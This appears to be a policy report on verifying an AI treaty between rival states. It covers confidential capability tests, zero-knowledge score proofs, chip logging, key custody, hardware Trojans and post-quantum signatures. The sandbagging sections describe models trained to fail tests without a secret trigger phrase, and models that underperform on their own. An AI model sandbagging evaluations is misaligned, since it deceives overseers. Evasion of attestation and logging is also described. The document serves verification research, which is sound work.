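By the rule of thumb used above, a threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would let a developer train a model with 70 billion weights on about 24 billion more tokens, the equivalent of more than 100,000 books. A lower threshold would catch more changes, including more ordinary experiments, but no practical threshold would catch every dangerous change. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens about weapons would take roughly 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which one H100 can do in half a day.

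This is why the table has separate rules for restricted data and for models in use. The data rule would be difficult to enforce. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors who monitor large-scale computation might be able to confirm that 90% of a leading model's training data follows a rule, but not necessarily that all of it does. The use rule gives inspectors another chance, because they can pick a chip that is serving users and test the model on it, whatever the state has declared about that model's ancestry.

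## Testing a declared model against capability limits without seeing its weights

Inspectors can test what a declared model can do, regardless of which models it was derived from. Suppose a treaty bans states from using any declared model that correctly answers more than 30% of a set of 1,000 short-answer questions about making biological weapons. China would not give its model M to American inspectors, and they would not show China their questions, so a confidential test has to establish whether M exceeds the limit without revealing either to the other side.

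### The trusted cluster

Under most proposals, the test would run on a trusted cluster, an isolated facility that could also re-run training and answers. Baker and colleagues describe how two rival governments could both trust one. The inspector supplies, guards and operates the computers, so the inspected state cannot rig the result. The state controls everything around the computers. It restricts what data can leave, watches the operators and their screens, and checks that nobody walks out with a storage device. A metal enclosure could block radio signals. Somebody might still bribe a guard, but the state already runs that risk in its own data centres.

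The cluster can be small, since a terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of 16 H100s. If M normally runs on Huawei chips and the cluster has Nvidia ones, China would have to convert its code. The alternative is to imitate the Huawei chips in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation. Small rounding differences between chips matter less in this test than in re-execution, because they would rarely change a score by much.

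A test of M could go like this:

1. Before the inspectors load any questions, China commits to M's weights and to the code that runs them.
2. China loads both into the cluster, which hashes them and compares the results with M's entry on the committed list.
3. The inspectors load their questions and marking scheme, which China cannot read.
4. A program that both sides have approved puts the questions to M, marks the answers and compares the score with 30%.
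5. The cluster releases one word, "pass" or "fail". China's staff check that nothing else leaves, and the two sides wipe the memory.

Cankaya also proposes running the same test on several machines from different suppliers and comparing the results, so that neither government depends on a single chip. In 2025 Harack and colleagues thought that a few years of serious effort would be enough for states to build a data centre for such tests and the hardware to record what other data centres do.

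Confidential computing could replace the guarded room. The chip encrypts everything in its memory and signs a hash of the software it has loaded. Each side checks that this hash belongs to the program it approved, then sends in its secrets in encrypted form. The result is only as reliable as the chip and its signing key. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined American or Chinese effort to break it.

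### How much a test reveals

China can accept test questions it is not allowed to read because the results contain so little information about the model. A pass-or-fail result contains at most one bit, and a terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. Even if inspectors ran 1,000 tests a year and extracted one bit of the weights from each, copying the model would take 8 billion years.

Releasing exact scores would be almost as safe, since a score out of 1,000 contains about 10 bits. Releasing the answers would be riskier, because a thousand answers of 500 tokens each would come to about 1.5 megabytes of text, which a rival could use to train its own model.

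Even a single bit can reveal sensitive information if the inspectors choose the question. They could ask M for the range of a new Chinese missile and mark the answer as a fail only if the figure is correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could limit what a test does, for instance by letting it run the model but not read individual weights. Improper questions would be harder for a program to detect. The inspectors could commit to their questions before the test and show them to China years later, once the questions are no longer in use, though they might never want to disclose questions about weapons.

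Harack gives two reasons for hiding the questions. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that knows the questions can prepare a model for them. For example, China could train M to get those 1,000 questions wrong while leaving the rest of M's knowledge intact.

### Connecting the tested model to the one in use

A test is useful only if the model China submits is the one it runs. Scher and Thiergart propose that the secure environment hash the weights and running code during the test, and that the servers that answer users do the same. If the signed hashes match, the model in use is the one that passed. In 2024 they rated this as moderately feasible and expected it to take between one and four years.

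Developers often change a model between outside testing and public release. Under a treaty, such a change would produce a new hash, and the state would have to show that the update was permitted or submit the new version for testing. If a company serves a version with weights rounded to 4 bits, the inspectors should test that version, or at least confirm that applying the declared rounding to the tested version produces it.

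The software around the model needs a commitment too. A company could test M with a filter that blocks questions about viruses, then remove the filter. If the limit concerns what M can do, the inspectors should switch off all filters during the test. Other software makes a model more capable by letting it search the web, run programs or work through a long task in steps. Cankaya would require states to commit to this software, known as scaffolding, and to get each combination of model and scaffolding approved before anyone uses it, even inside the company.

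### Trials with real organisations

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried out a confidential test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used an H100 and an AMD processor with confidential computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential data, so nothing in the test was secret.

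A researcher wrote the test code using a mock model and mock questions. Staff on both sides then reviewed the code, checked the signed hashes and approved the run. The protected part of the machine, called an enclave, received the model and questions through encrypted connections, returned the result to the researcher and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reaching agreement.

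The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint computation and complete it in half an hour. It was weaker evidence that they could protect valuable secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the researcher could see the model's full architecture and that Anthropic could read the test code.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind repeated the exercise with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one test with prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops tests for AI systems. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.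 Both tests were run without showing Google the prompts or giving the testers access to the weights.

Google also wanted to hide some of the code that runs Gemini, which made it harder for the testers to be sure that the code would not copy the prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits hidden code to an approved list of operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out. But Gemini depends on proprietary operations that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI had to accept code that it could not fully inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running. An auditor might accept a company's own verification, but a government inspecting a rival state would not accept that state's.

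The AVERI test released more than a pass or fail result, because AVERI's staff decrypted and marked Gemini's answers. A treaty test would need a reliable way to mark answers inside the cluster.

The Gemini test ran on a single H100, which is too small for the largest models. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described confidential computing as better suited to single-chip checks until protection for whole clusters was ready. Harack wrote the same month that states and companies could already apply the method from the 2024 trial at scale. The trials so far do not support that claim for a model with a terabyte of weights, and Trask and colleagues leave tests on many connected chips to future work.

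### Proving a score without a shared cluster

If the two governments cannot agree on a cluster, China could test M on its own computers and prove the score in zero knowledge. South and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers could prove test results this way. *zkLLMPoT*, published in October 2026, describes a protocol for language models. The auditor chooses the type of score and the passing range, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that. The developer then runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the claimed score.

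The measurements cover models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. For a text of 512 tokens, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. At 131 seconds each, proving the results for 1,000 questions would take about 36 hours. These times come from measuring a model's main operations separately on synthetic numbers and adding the results, so a complete proof might take longer.

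The score measures how well a model predicts a given text, such as the correct answer to a question. It would work for a multiple-choice test, but not for a test in which the model spends hours planning an experiment using tools. The protocol also relies on an elliptic curve, and a state that could break the curve could prove a false score.

Unlike a trusted cluster, the protocol reveals the questions to the developer. By then the developer can no longer change the committed model, but the inspectors cannot safely reuse the questions. The inspectors would also be giving a rival government a set of questions about biological weapons.

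The protocol is meant to catch developers who exaggerate what their models can do, but a state cheating on a capability limit wants its model to score low. If China commits to M's weights before it sees the test questions, it can't train M to fail those particular questions, but it could still have trained M to fail at the whole subject.

### Why a model may score below its ability

Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. China could train M to answer questions about viruses badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. M might then score 5% in the cluster and 60% in a Chinese laboratory, with the same weights and the same hash. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score of 5% would reveal the sandbagging, because guessing gives about 25% and M could do so much worse only by identifying the right answers and avoiding them. China could avoid being detected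 this way by training M to score about 25%.

Scher and Thiergart note that a model might also underperform on purpose without its developer's involvement. They think it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced model.

A model can also score below its potential without anyone cheating. Suppose M solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of attempts, and its users can tell when a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 89%, so M would meet a 30% limit if tested with one attempt per problem but exceed it with ten. Tools and longer reasoning can raise performance too, so the limit means little unless the treaty also specifies the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time allowed. Even then, somebody may later discover a technique that makes the same weights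 more capable. A state might also combine several models that each pass. Harack and colleagues list aggregate models, along with sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges in testing.

### Fine-tuning during the test

Inspectors can try to bring out hidden ability by training M further inside the cluster on correct answers to some questions, then testing it on others. A model that already knows the subject should improve faster than one that has to learn it. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples needs little computation.

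The treaty could apply the limit to the score after an agreed amount of this training. The two sides would then not have to argue about whether M knew the material beforehand. They would need to erase the retrained copy, which could be more dangerous than the original.

Fine-tuning makes sandbagging harder but does not rule it out. A state could look for ways to make a model resist retraining, and it could practise on its own computers for as long as it liked. The inspectors might also choose poor training examples. Good testers look at early results and decide what to try next, which is difficult to combine with secrecy. Baker and colleagues compare three options:

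| Who runs the test | Can it adapt to early results? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program | No | Misses abilities that its designers did not anticipate |
| Human inspectors | Yes | They remember what they saw |
| An AI agent | Yes, if capable enough | Both sides have to trust the agent |

The agent's advantage over human inspectors is that the two sides can wipe its memory. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have improved a lot since then, so getting both sides to trust an agent is now probably harder than making one that can do the work. An American agent might search M for secrets, and a Chinese one might overlook violations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two countries could build the agent together.

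Human inspectors may still be the better choice for early agreements. Scher and Thiergart expect tests involving fine-tuning or access to a model's internals to be complicated to run through confidential computing, because both sides would have to approve all the code and decide in advance what the testers may see. Inspectors in a well-guarded data centre could work more freely.

### Safety margins

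A treaty can also set the limit below the level that worries its parties, to allow for ability that the test fails to bring out. Part of this margin covers chance. If M would get 32% right on an unlimited supply of similar questions, it would score 30% or less, and so pass, on about 9% of 1,000-question tests. With ten tries on fresh questions, it would have roughly a 60% chance of passing at least once. The treaty would therefore have to count every attempt, not just the best one. An honest state's model could also fail by chance, since a model with a true rate of 28% would fail about 7% of the time.

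The rest of the margin is a matter of judgement. If experts think that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50%, and that better tools and techniques could add 20 points, the limit should be 30%. But the 20 points are a guess about techniques that may not exist yet, and every extra point of margin bans more models that are harmless. States that want to use those models will press for a smaller margin.

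### Repeating tests as they age

A test becomes less useful as its questions leak and as people find new ways to use models. In their paper on the Gemini tests, Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. Leaked questions usually inflate scores, but a state facing a capability limit could use them to train a model to fail the test.

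Baker and colleagues suggest retesting models at regular intervals of training computation or of performance on standard tests. Cankaya would let the treaty's tests change as testing methods improve. A committed inventory makes it easier to apply newer tests to older models if the treaty requires states to keep the weights of listed models. Inspectors could then run a 2028 test on a 2026 model and confirm from its hash that nobody had changed it. If the model failed, the state would have to stop using it in declared data centres, but that would not undo two years of use or recall copies that a company had already released.

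Records of a model's ordinary use provide another check on sandbagging, because a model that hides an ability during tests has to show it when it does real work. A trusted cluster could examine a random sample of the conversations recorded by the data centre's gateway and look for M completing tasks it had failed in the test. This might expose a state that used the hidden ability every day, but it would probably miss a few hundred conversations among billions. Intelligence agencies could look for wider signs, such as economic or military results that the declared models could not explain. Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, cyber operations and AI research, may be hard to detect.

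### Whether a score can serve as a treaty limit

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is much stronger evidence that a model exceeds a limit than a low score is that it complies. A model with little knowledge of viruses is very unlikely to answer hundreds of new questions about them correctly, whereas a capable model can get them wrong for several reasons. A treaty can therefore use a high score to keep a model out of use until its developer deals with the risk, but it should not use a low score to exempt a model from other limits or from monitoring.

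A high score can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. A model might correctly answer questions about the theory of making a virus without being able to help anyone make one. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule about a score may not match the policy goal behind it, even if inspectors can verify the score perfectly. Where a precise rule is impossible, they suggest a cautious threshold that experts review from time to time.

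Scher and Thiergart see tests as a more direct measure of progress in AI than the amount of computation used in training. That is a good reason to add tests to a limit on training computation, but not to replace the limit, because sandbagging can lower M's score without changing the amount of computation used to train it. Inspectors can check that amount against chip logs and the training transcript. If M passes its tests but took far more computation to train than other models with similar scores, inspectors should test it again with more fine-tuning.

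## Who controls the hardware and the signing keys

Chip logs and signed test results are useful evidence only if the inspected state can't forge them. Suppose a Huawei chip in Guizhou logs a hash of the weights in its memory and signs the entry with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. American inspectors check the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not make them. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key. Inspectors also have to trust the chip's software, the company that approved the software and the factory that made the chip before they can conclude that the entry is true.

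### The chain behind one log entry

Each chip has its own private key, and the chipmaker vouches for it by signing the matching public key. Anyone with a copy of the private key could sign false entries on a laptop. A chipmaker that generates the keys itself could keep copies, and a state could try to extract keys from chips it owns. Baker and colleagues therefore require that the state cannot read or overwrite a key without leaving signs of tampering.

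In secure boot, a small program permanently fixed in the chip's circuits at the factory checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. The chip can also hash each piece as it loads and sign the result with a private key. Inspectors can compare this signed statement, called an attestation, with the hashes of approved firmware. The permanent program and the private key form the chip's root of trust, because the chip has nothing more basic to check them against.

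A state might switch secure boot off, if the chip allows it, or load an old approved version of the firmware that has no logging. It might also install the logging firmware just before an inspection. Shavit suggests that chips refuse older versions and attest to their firmware well before inspectors arrive. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware.

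The chip accepts only firmware that the chipmaker has signed, so the chipmaker decides what its chips log. Shavit notes that Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. He also warns that a chipmaker and the inspected state could collude on firmware with a hidden way to disable the logging.

The factory or the designer could add a hidden circuit, or hardware Trojan, that leaks the key or stops the logging when it receives a secret signal. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of Trojans mainly in design and manufacturing. Making chips domestically does not remove this risk. A researcher quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* points out that a domestic factory can have spies too, and that outsiders can pressure its staff.

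When American inspectors visit a Chinese data centre, the likely cheat depends on whose chips are in it:

| Link in the chain | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Huawei could keep copies for the Chinese government | China could extract keys; Nvidia could keep copies and help the US forge evidence against China |
| Boot process | China could load old or altered firmware | China could load old or altered firmware |
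| Firmware signature | China could order Huawei to approve firmware that skips the logging | The US could order Nvidia to approve firmware that spies on China or disables the chips |
| Design and factory | China could have a hidden circuit added to conceal violations | The US could press Nvidia to hide a circuit for spying or sabotage |

The inspectors have more reason to worry if the chips are Huawei's, while China has more reason to worry if they are Nvidia's. A Chinese inspection of Nvidia chips in Texas would raise the same problem as an American inspection of Huawei chips in Guizhou.

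### Four ways to hold the keys

Each chip has its own internal keys, but a single firmware-signing key may control millions of chips. A treaty could leave that key with the chipmaker, give it to an international body, or require signatures from both governments. Alternatively, each side could install its own logging chip, with its own keys, beside the AI chips.

| Who holds the keys | Main cost | If somebody steals a key | If the holder refuses to use it |
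|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Very little, since this is normal practice | The thief can approve false firmware for every chip that accepts the key | Security flaws go unrepaired |
| International body | Experts to review every update, and strong protection for a very attractive target | The same, perhaps for several countries' chips at once | Updates stop for everyone |
| Both governments | Two reviews of every update | The thief still needs the other government's key | Either government can block an urgent repair |
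| Each side, on its own chip | Extra hardware in every server, and precautions against spying | The thief can forge one side's log but not the other's | One log stops and the other continues |

Moving the firmware-signing key from a chipmaker to an international body may be technically simple. Baker and colleagues describe using key revocation, in which chips stop accepting an old key and start accepting a new one. Reviewing the firmware is harder but necessary, because a body that signed whatever a chipmaker such as Huawei sent it would add no protection.

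Joint signing seems best suited to a treaty between rivals if the logging firmware is small and rarely changes. Adding a neutral third party and accepting any two of three signatures would stop one government from blocking repairs. But the neutral party and one government could then approve firmware over the other's objections.

Revoking a stolen key does not protect log entries signed before the revocation. Suppose China extracts a chip's private key in March and inspectors find out in June. They can reject new entries from that chip, but they can't tell which entries since March are genuine. China could also use the key to forge the chip's entire log, back to its first day. Inspectors can prevent this by collecting the log's hashes every day.

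If a flaw exposes the keys in a whole generation of chips, revoking them could leave a country with no chips that inspectors trust. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Withholding a key can do more damage if chips need regular permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips with many small security circuits that each check a signed, single-use licence. Whoever held the licensing key could shut down a rival's data centres by not issuing licences.

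Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a few of the inspected state's own chips issue the licences and inspectors monitor all communication with them. Inspectors would see every request but could not refuse one. Chips in a hidden data centre would have to request licences to keep running, which would reveal the data centre to inspectors. The state would probably want spare licensing chips in a secure place, in case somebody sabotaged the originals.

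### Checking chips that somebody else made

Inspectors have to establish that a chip's design has no backdoor and that the chip matches the design. An open design helps with the first task. OpenTitan, which Google helped start, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed for data-centre chips, are roots of trust whose designs anyone can read. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes going through a design one decision at a time with the other side's experts and investigating any choice the designers can't justify.

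Such a review is much more practical for a small root of trust than for a whole AI chip. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) finds that proving a design's security mathematically becomes difficult as chips grow more complex, and that simulations are detailed but slow. Baker and colleagues warn that even a secure root of trust could be a decoy that the rest of the chip ignores, so inspectors would also have to check how the two connect.

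To find out whether real chips match the design, inspectors could take some of them apart:

1. They choose chips at random from working servers, so the chipmaker cannot supply specially made samples.
2. They remove the chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope.
3. They compare the images with the layout that the designer disclosed.
4. They work out the circuit from the layout and compare it with the disclosed circuit.

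Stripping chips in a laboratory destroys them, but a small sample can be enough. If a state has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random sample of 229 has a 90% chance of including at least one tampered chip. At $30,000 each, the 229 chips would cost about $7 million, plus the laboratory work.

Modern chips can have up to 100 layers and features a few nanometres across, so a full scan takes time. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only the security circuits, or taking 100 copies of a chip and examining a different layer of each. Using separate copies works if every chip contains the same Trojan, but could easily miss one that is in only a few. Baker and colleagues also list matching a scanned layout to its design as an open research problem.

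The scan could also expose a false speed rating. If a designer understated a chip's speed, the state could use the spare time for undeclared work. Inspectors could estimate the true speed by comparing the chip with known ones, or calculate it from the scanned circuits and a measurement of the clock.

Once inspectors are satisfied with a batch of chips, they could seal the servers in tamper-evident enclosures, check a random sample of the seals, and monitor the rest by camera. Sealing a server doesn't detect a Trojan already in a chip, so the other checks have to come first.

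*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys possible attacks and defences from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. According to Cankaya and colleagues, who draw on the survey, a capable state could hide a Trojan in a circuit block licensed from another company, alter the chemical treatment of the silicon, or swap one piece of silicon for another inside the finished package. A software update could not repair any of these.

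Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose failure would do the most harm. For a treaty, that would mean putting most of the effort into the logging hardware and the trusted cluster, and much less into the millions of chips they monitor. Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral organisations to carry out checks, and ways for companies to share data without revealing trade secrets.

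### Attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data and keys even from the machine's owner. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on it. Battering RAM and WireTap worked against DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published in October by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix, also worked against the newer DDR5.

The TEE.fail researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from systems with Intel's and AMD's latest protections. The device cost about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on those processors, so the researchers could also forge attestations for its AI chips. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that an attacker could run AI workloads with no protection. A state could use a forged attestation to show inspectors a record from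 a protected chip while an unprotected one did the work.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks, SecurityWeek reports. Neither company planned a fix, according to SC Media. That position is reasonable for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and mainly fear hackers. Under a treaty, however, the party most likely to cheat owns the building and can open the servers whenever nobody is watching.

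Some weaknesses can be exploited without installing a device in the machine. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check the signature on microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions, so attackers could load malicious code. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and roots of trust. As an example of improved security elsewhere, they note that jailbreaking an iPhone, which means getting around its secure boot, was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with very old software.

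Because of these attacks, confidential computing cannot be relied on alone in a data centre that the inspected state controls. It could still be used in a trusted cluster, where each side has guards who can stop the other from opening a server.

### Watching the other side's device

Rivals could avoid some of these problems by not sharing a processor. In Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, each side supplies some of the devices and monitors the other side's devices through passive optical splitters. The splitters run no software that anyone could tamper with, and optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop the monitoring side from interfering with the signal.

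The method works because each side knows what the other's device should produce. China has the original traffic, so it can calculate the American processor's hashes itself, and the United States can check that a Chinese device forwards those hashes unchanged. A Trojan in either device could still cause a fault, but it would be hard to cheat with one without the other side noticing.

After a mismatch, each government could blame the other's equipment. The treaty would need a procedure for this, such as stopping the link and letting both sides examine the devices.

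Splitters cannot replace the log inside a chip, because American inspectors don't know what is in the chip's memory and so can't calculate the correct hash. Splitters are better suited to traffic, which both sides can record as it passes. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest using similar taps around the machines that re-run a state's work, so that inspectors could use the same type of chip as the state without trusting it.

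### How long a signature has to last

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It did so partly because of weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found in current cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the basis of most digital signatures, were affected.

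Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery behind this advice was new and valid. NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up their transition, starting with the highest-risk systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migrations by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The digital signatures used to verify a treaty have to stay secure for different lengths of time. The signature on a log entry has to resist forgery only until the inspectors have received the entry and the state has acknowledged it, because both sides can then rely on their copies. A firmware signature scheme has to stay secure for as long as the chips are in service. If it fails earlier, the state can sign firmware that omits the logging, and every chip that still trusts the scheme will accept it.

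Replacing the signature scheme may be impossible if the factory fixed the signature check in the chip. A check that software can update would solve this, but whoever controls the updates could weaken it. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is changing faster than usual and that organisations have to keep pace. For treaty chips, a sensible compromise would be to build in two signature schemes from the start and require both signatures on all firmware.

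NIST's standards offer a suitable pair of signature schemes, ML-DSA, which is based on mathematical structures called lattices, and SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Anthropic's theoretical attack on lattices does not break ML-DSA. CIRG adds that the attack currently needs far more computation than older attacks, which are themselves impractical, but expects it to improve. The panel recommends using the highest security level that each application can support.

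Chips could also sign each log entry with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which would require little storage. At the highest security level, an ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes and a compact SLH-DSA signature is 29,792, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. If 100,000 chips each logged one entry every ten days, a year of double signatures would take up about 126 gigabytes. Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because if their permanent boot program accepts only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, inspectors would have to depend on seals, cameras and external devices until the state replaced the chips.

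A government may also learn that a scheme is broken long before its rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government before announcing them and have not published their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. If a treaty with China had been in force, the United States might have been able to forge signatures that China still trusted.

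## What states would reveal and what they could keep secret

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

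Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state could use what it learns to attack or out-arm the other. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. An AI treaty would face it even if its cryptography worked perfectly and inspectors never saw any model weights.

### Two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, secret arming does not pay if:

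[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the most the other state could offer as a reward for keeping the deal. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to detect at least a third of attempts if G is 50, and at least two thirds if G is 80.

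The second condition sets an upper limit on τ, because more intrusive monitoring also reveals more military secrets. If the monitoring state would rather exploit those secrets than keep the deal once τ passed 50%, the first deal in the example would be possible but not the second. Without this limit, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything.

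Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. In the 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then decided that the United States could not accept such inspections itself. They later found a narrower way to distinguish two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes as identical on the outside. A sensor at one factory would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one.

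Harack and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They expect the trade-off to be worse when the information is more sensitive or a check exposes more than it needs to, and milder when the other side's spies already know most of what the check would reveal. AI looks like a hard case, because models are small, easy to move and similar in civilian and military use. Comparing hashes helps in the same way as the missile sensor, because it reveals only whether the hashes match. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, because inspectors visiting a data centre inside a missile base would see the base, which cryptography can't hide.

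### Why the use of chips is more sensitive than their ownership

Baker and colleagues consider declaring how chips are used more sensitive than declaring who owns them, because a record of use would contain model weights and algorithms, which a rival could steal and use immediately. A list of data centres would be much less useful to a competitor. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

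That ranking makes sense for commercial data centres, which are hard to hide anyway, but less so for military ones. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist disclosing the location of all their chips, partly because the information could help someone plan a cyberattack. They suggest putting some chips in containers, which inspectors would examine and fit with monitoring hardware before the military moved them to secret locations.

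### What the shape of a declaration reveals

Suppose China has committed to a list of 40 models and inspectors see only hashes and test results. The inspectors could still learn a good deal from the pattern of what they receive, and China could learn something from their requests.

| What is visible | What it might reveal | Countermeasure | Cost to the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | Size of the AI programme | Empty entries that look like real ones | Random draws find mostly empty entries |
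| Date of each change | When a new model is ready | New root on fixed dates, whether or not the list has changed | Later news of changes |
| Model size and training compute | Budget and efficiency | Broad size bands | Growth within a band is invisible |
| Volume of logged traffic | How busy a data centre is | Filler traffic at a constant rate | Wasted challenges, and idle chips are harder to notice |
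| Entries that inspectors challenge | What they suspect, and perhaps who told them | Random challenges mixed with chosen ones | Many extra checks |

China could hide how many models it has by padding its hash tree with dummy entries. A tree with 64 leaves hides whether China has 40 models or 60, but doubling it to 128 would suggest that China had more than 64. China could start with 1,024 leaves, which would lengthen each proof only from six hashes to ten. But if China had 40 models, inspectors who opened leaves at random would need about 250 draws to find ten real entries, instead of 16 with 64 leaves. Finding ten in 250 would also suggest a total of about 40. Inspectors could avoid both problems by picking chips at random instead of entries.

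If China published a new root only when it finished a model, the publication date would reveal when the model was finished. Publishing on a fixed schedule hides this only if China also gives every entry a new random value each time. Otherwise, an unchanged root would show that the inventory had not changed, and comparing the neighbouring hashes in two successive proofs could show which part of the tree had changed. The new values also prevent inspectors from seeing that an unopened entry has stayed the same.

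With a monthly root, a model could run for weeks before it was on the list. If the treaty required listing before use, China would have to wait for the next root before running the model. Publishing a root daily would cut either delay to a day, and each root is only 32 bytes. Bookings at the trusted cluster could also reveal when China had a new model, so it might need fixed test slots, which it would fill with old models when it had no new one.

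An exact figure for training compute, combined with a model's public test scores, would show how efficient China's training methods were. Declaring a band instead would reveal less. If each band covered a factor of ten, a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would look the same as one trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The edges of the bands should match the treaty's limits, so that a declaration still shows whether a model exceeds them. Bands also make it harder to compare declared training with the work the chips did, since ten models in this band could account for anything from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A trusted cluster could add up the exact figures and report only whether they fit the chip records.

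China might also pad every file to a terabyte so that inspectors could not infer a model's size from the amount of data entering the cluster. The treaty would have to specify the padding exactly, because a 200-gigabyte model would leave 800 gigabytes to fill, enough space for four more models of the same size.

Inspectors could estimate the traffic through the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues by counting the hashes they receive. A sudden rise at a military data centre at three in the morning might be the first sign of an operation. The inspected state already controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, so that the inspectors' equipment can't use the timing to send signals. To hide changes in traffic, the state could also add filler packets in quiet periods to keep the number of hashes constant.

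A constant packet rate would also help inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a state could hide up to 19 bits in the number of packets it sends every 10 milliseconds over a 100-gigabit link, and they propose fixing that number by adding filler packets. The state would have to generate the filler from a secret seed it had committed to in advance. This is because inspectors could recognise blank filler by its hashes, and filler the state chose freely could carry hidden messages.

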